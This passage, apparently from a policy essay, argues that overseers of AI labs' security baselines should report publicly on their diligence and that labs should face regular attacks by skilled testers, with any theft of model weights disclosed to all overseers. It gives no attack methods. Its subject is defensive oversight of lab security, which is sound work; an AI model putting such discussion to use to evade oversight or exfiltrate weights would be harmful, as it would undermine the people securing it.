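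The best reply is to make overseers' neglect public and to test the baseline as well as read it. The law could require each overseer to report publicly each year how many of its members had read the annex, when they last questioned the analysts, and whether anyone disagreed with the result. It could also require regular attacks by skilled testers free to use any method a real spy might choose, including methods missing from the official description. If the testers copied a lab's weights by a route the baseline had left out, all the overseers would have to be told, whether or not they had read the annex.
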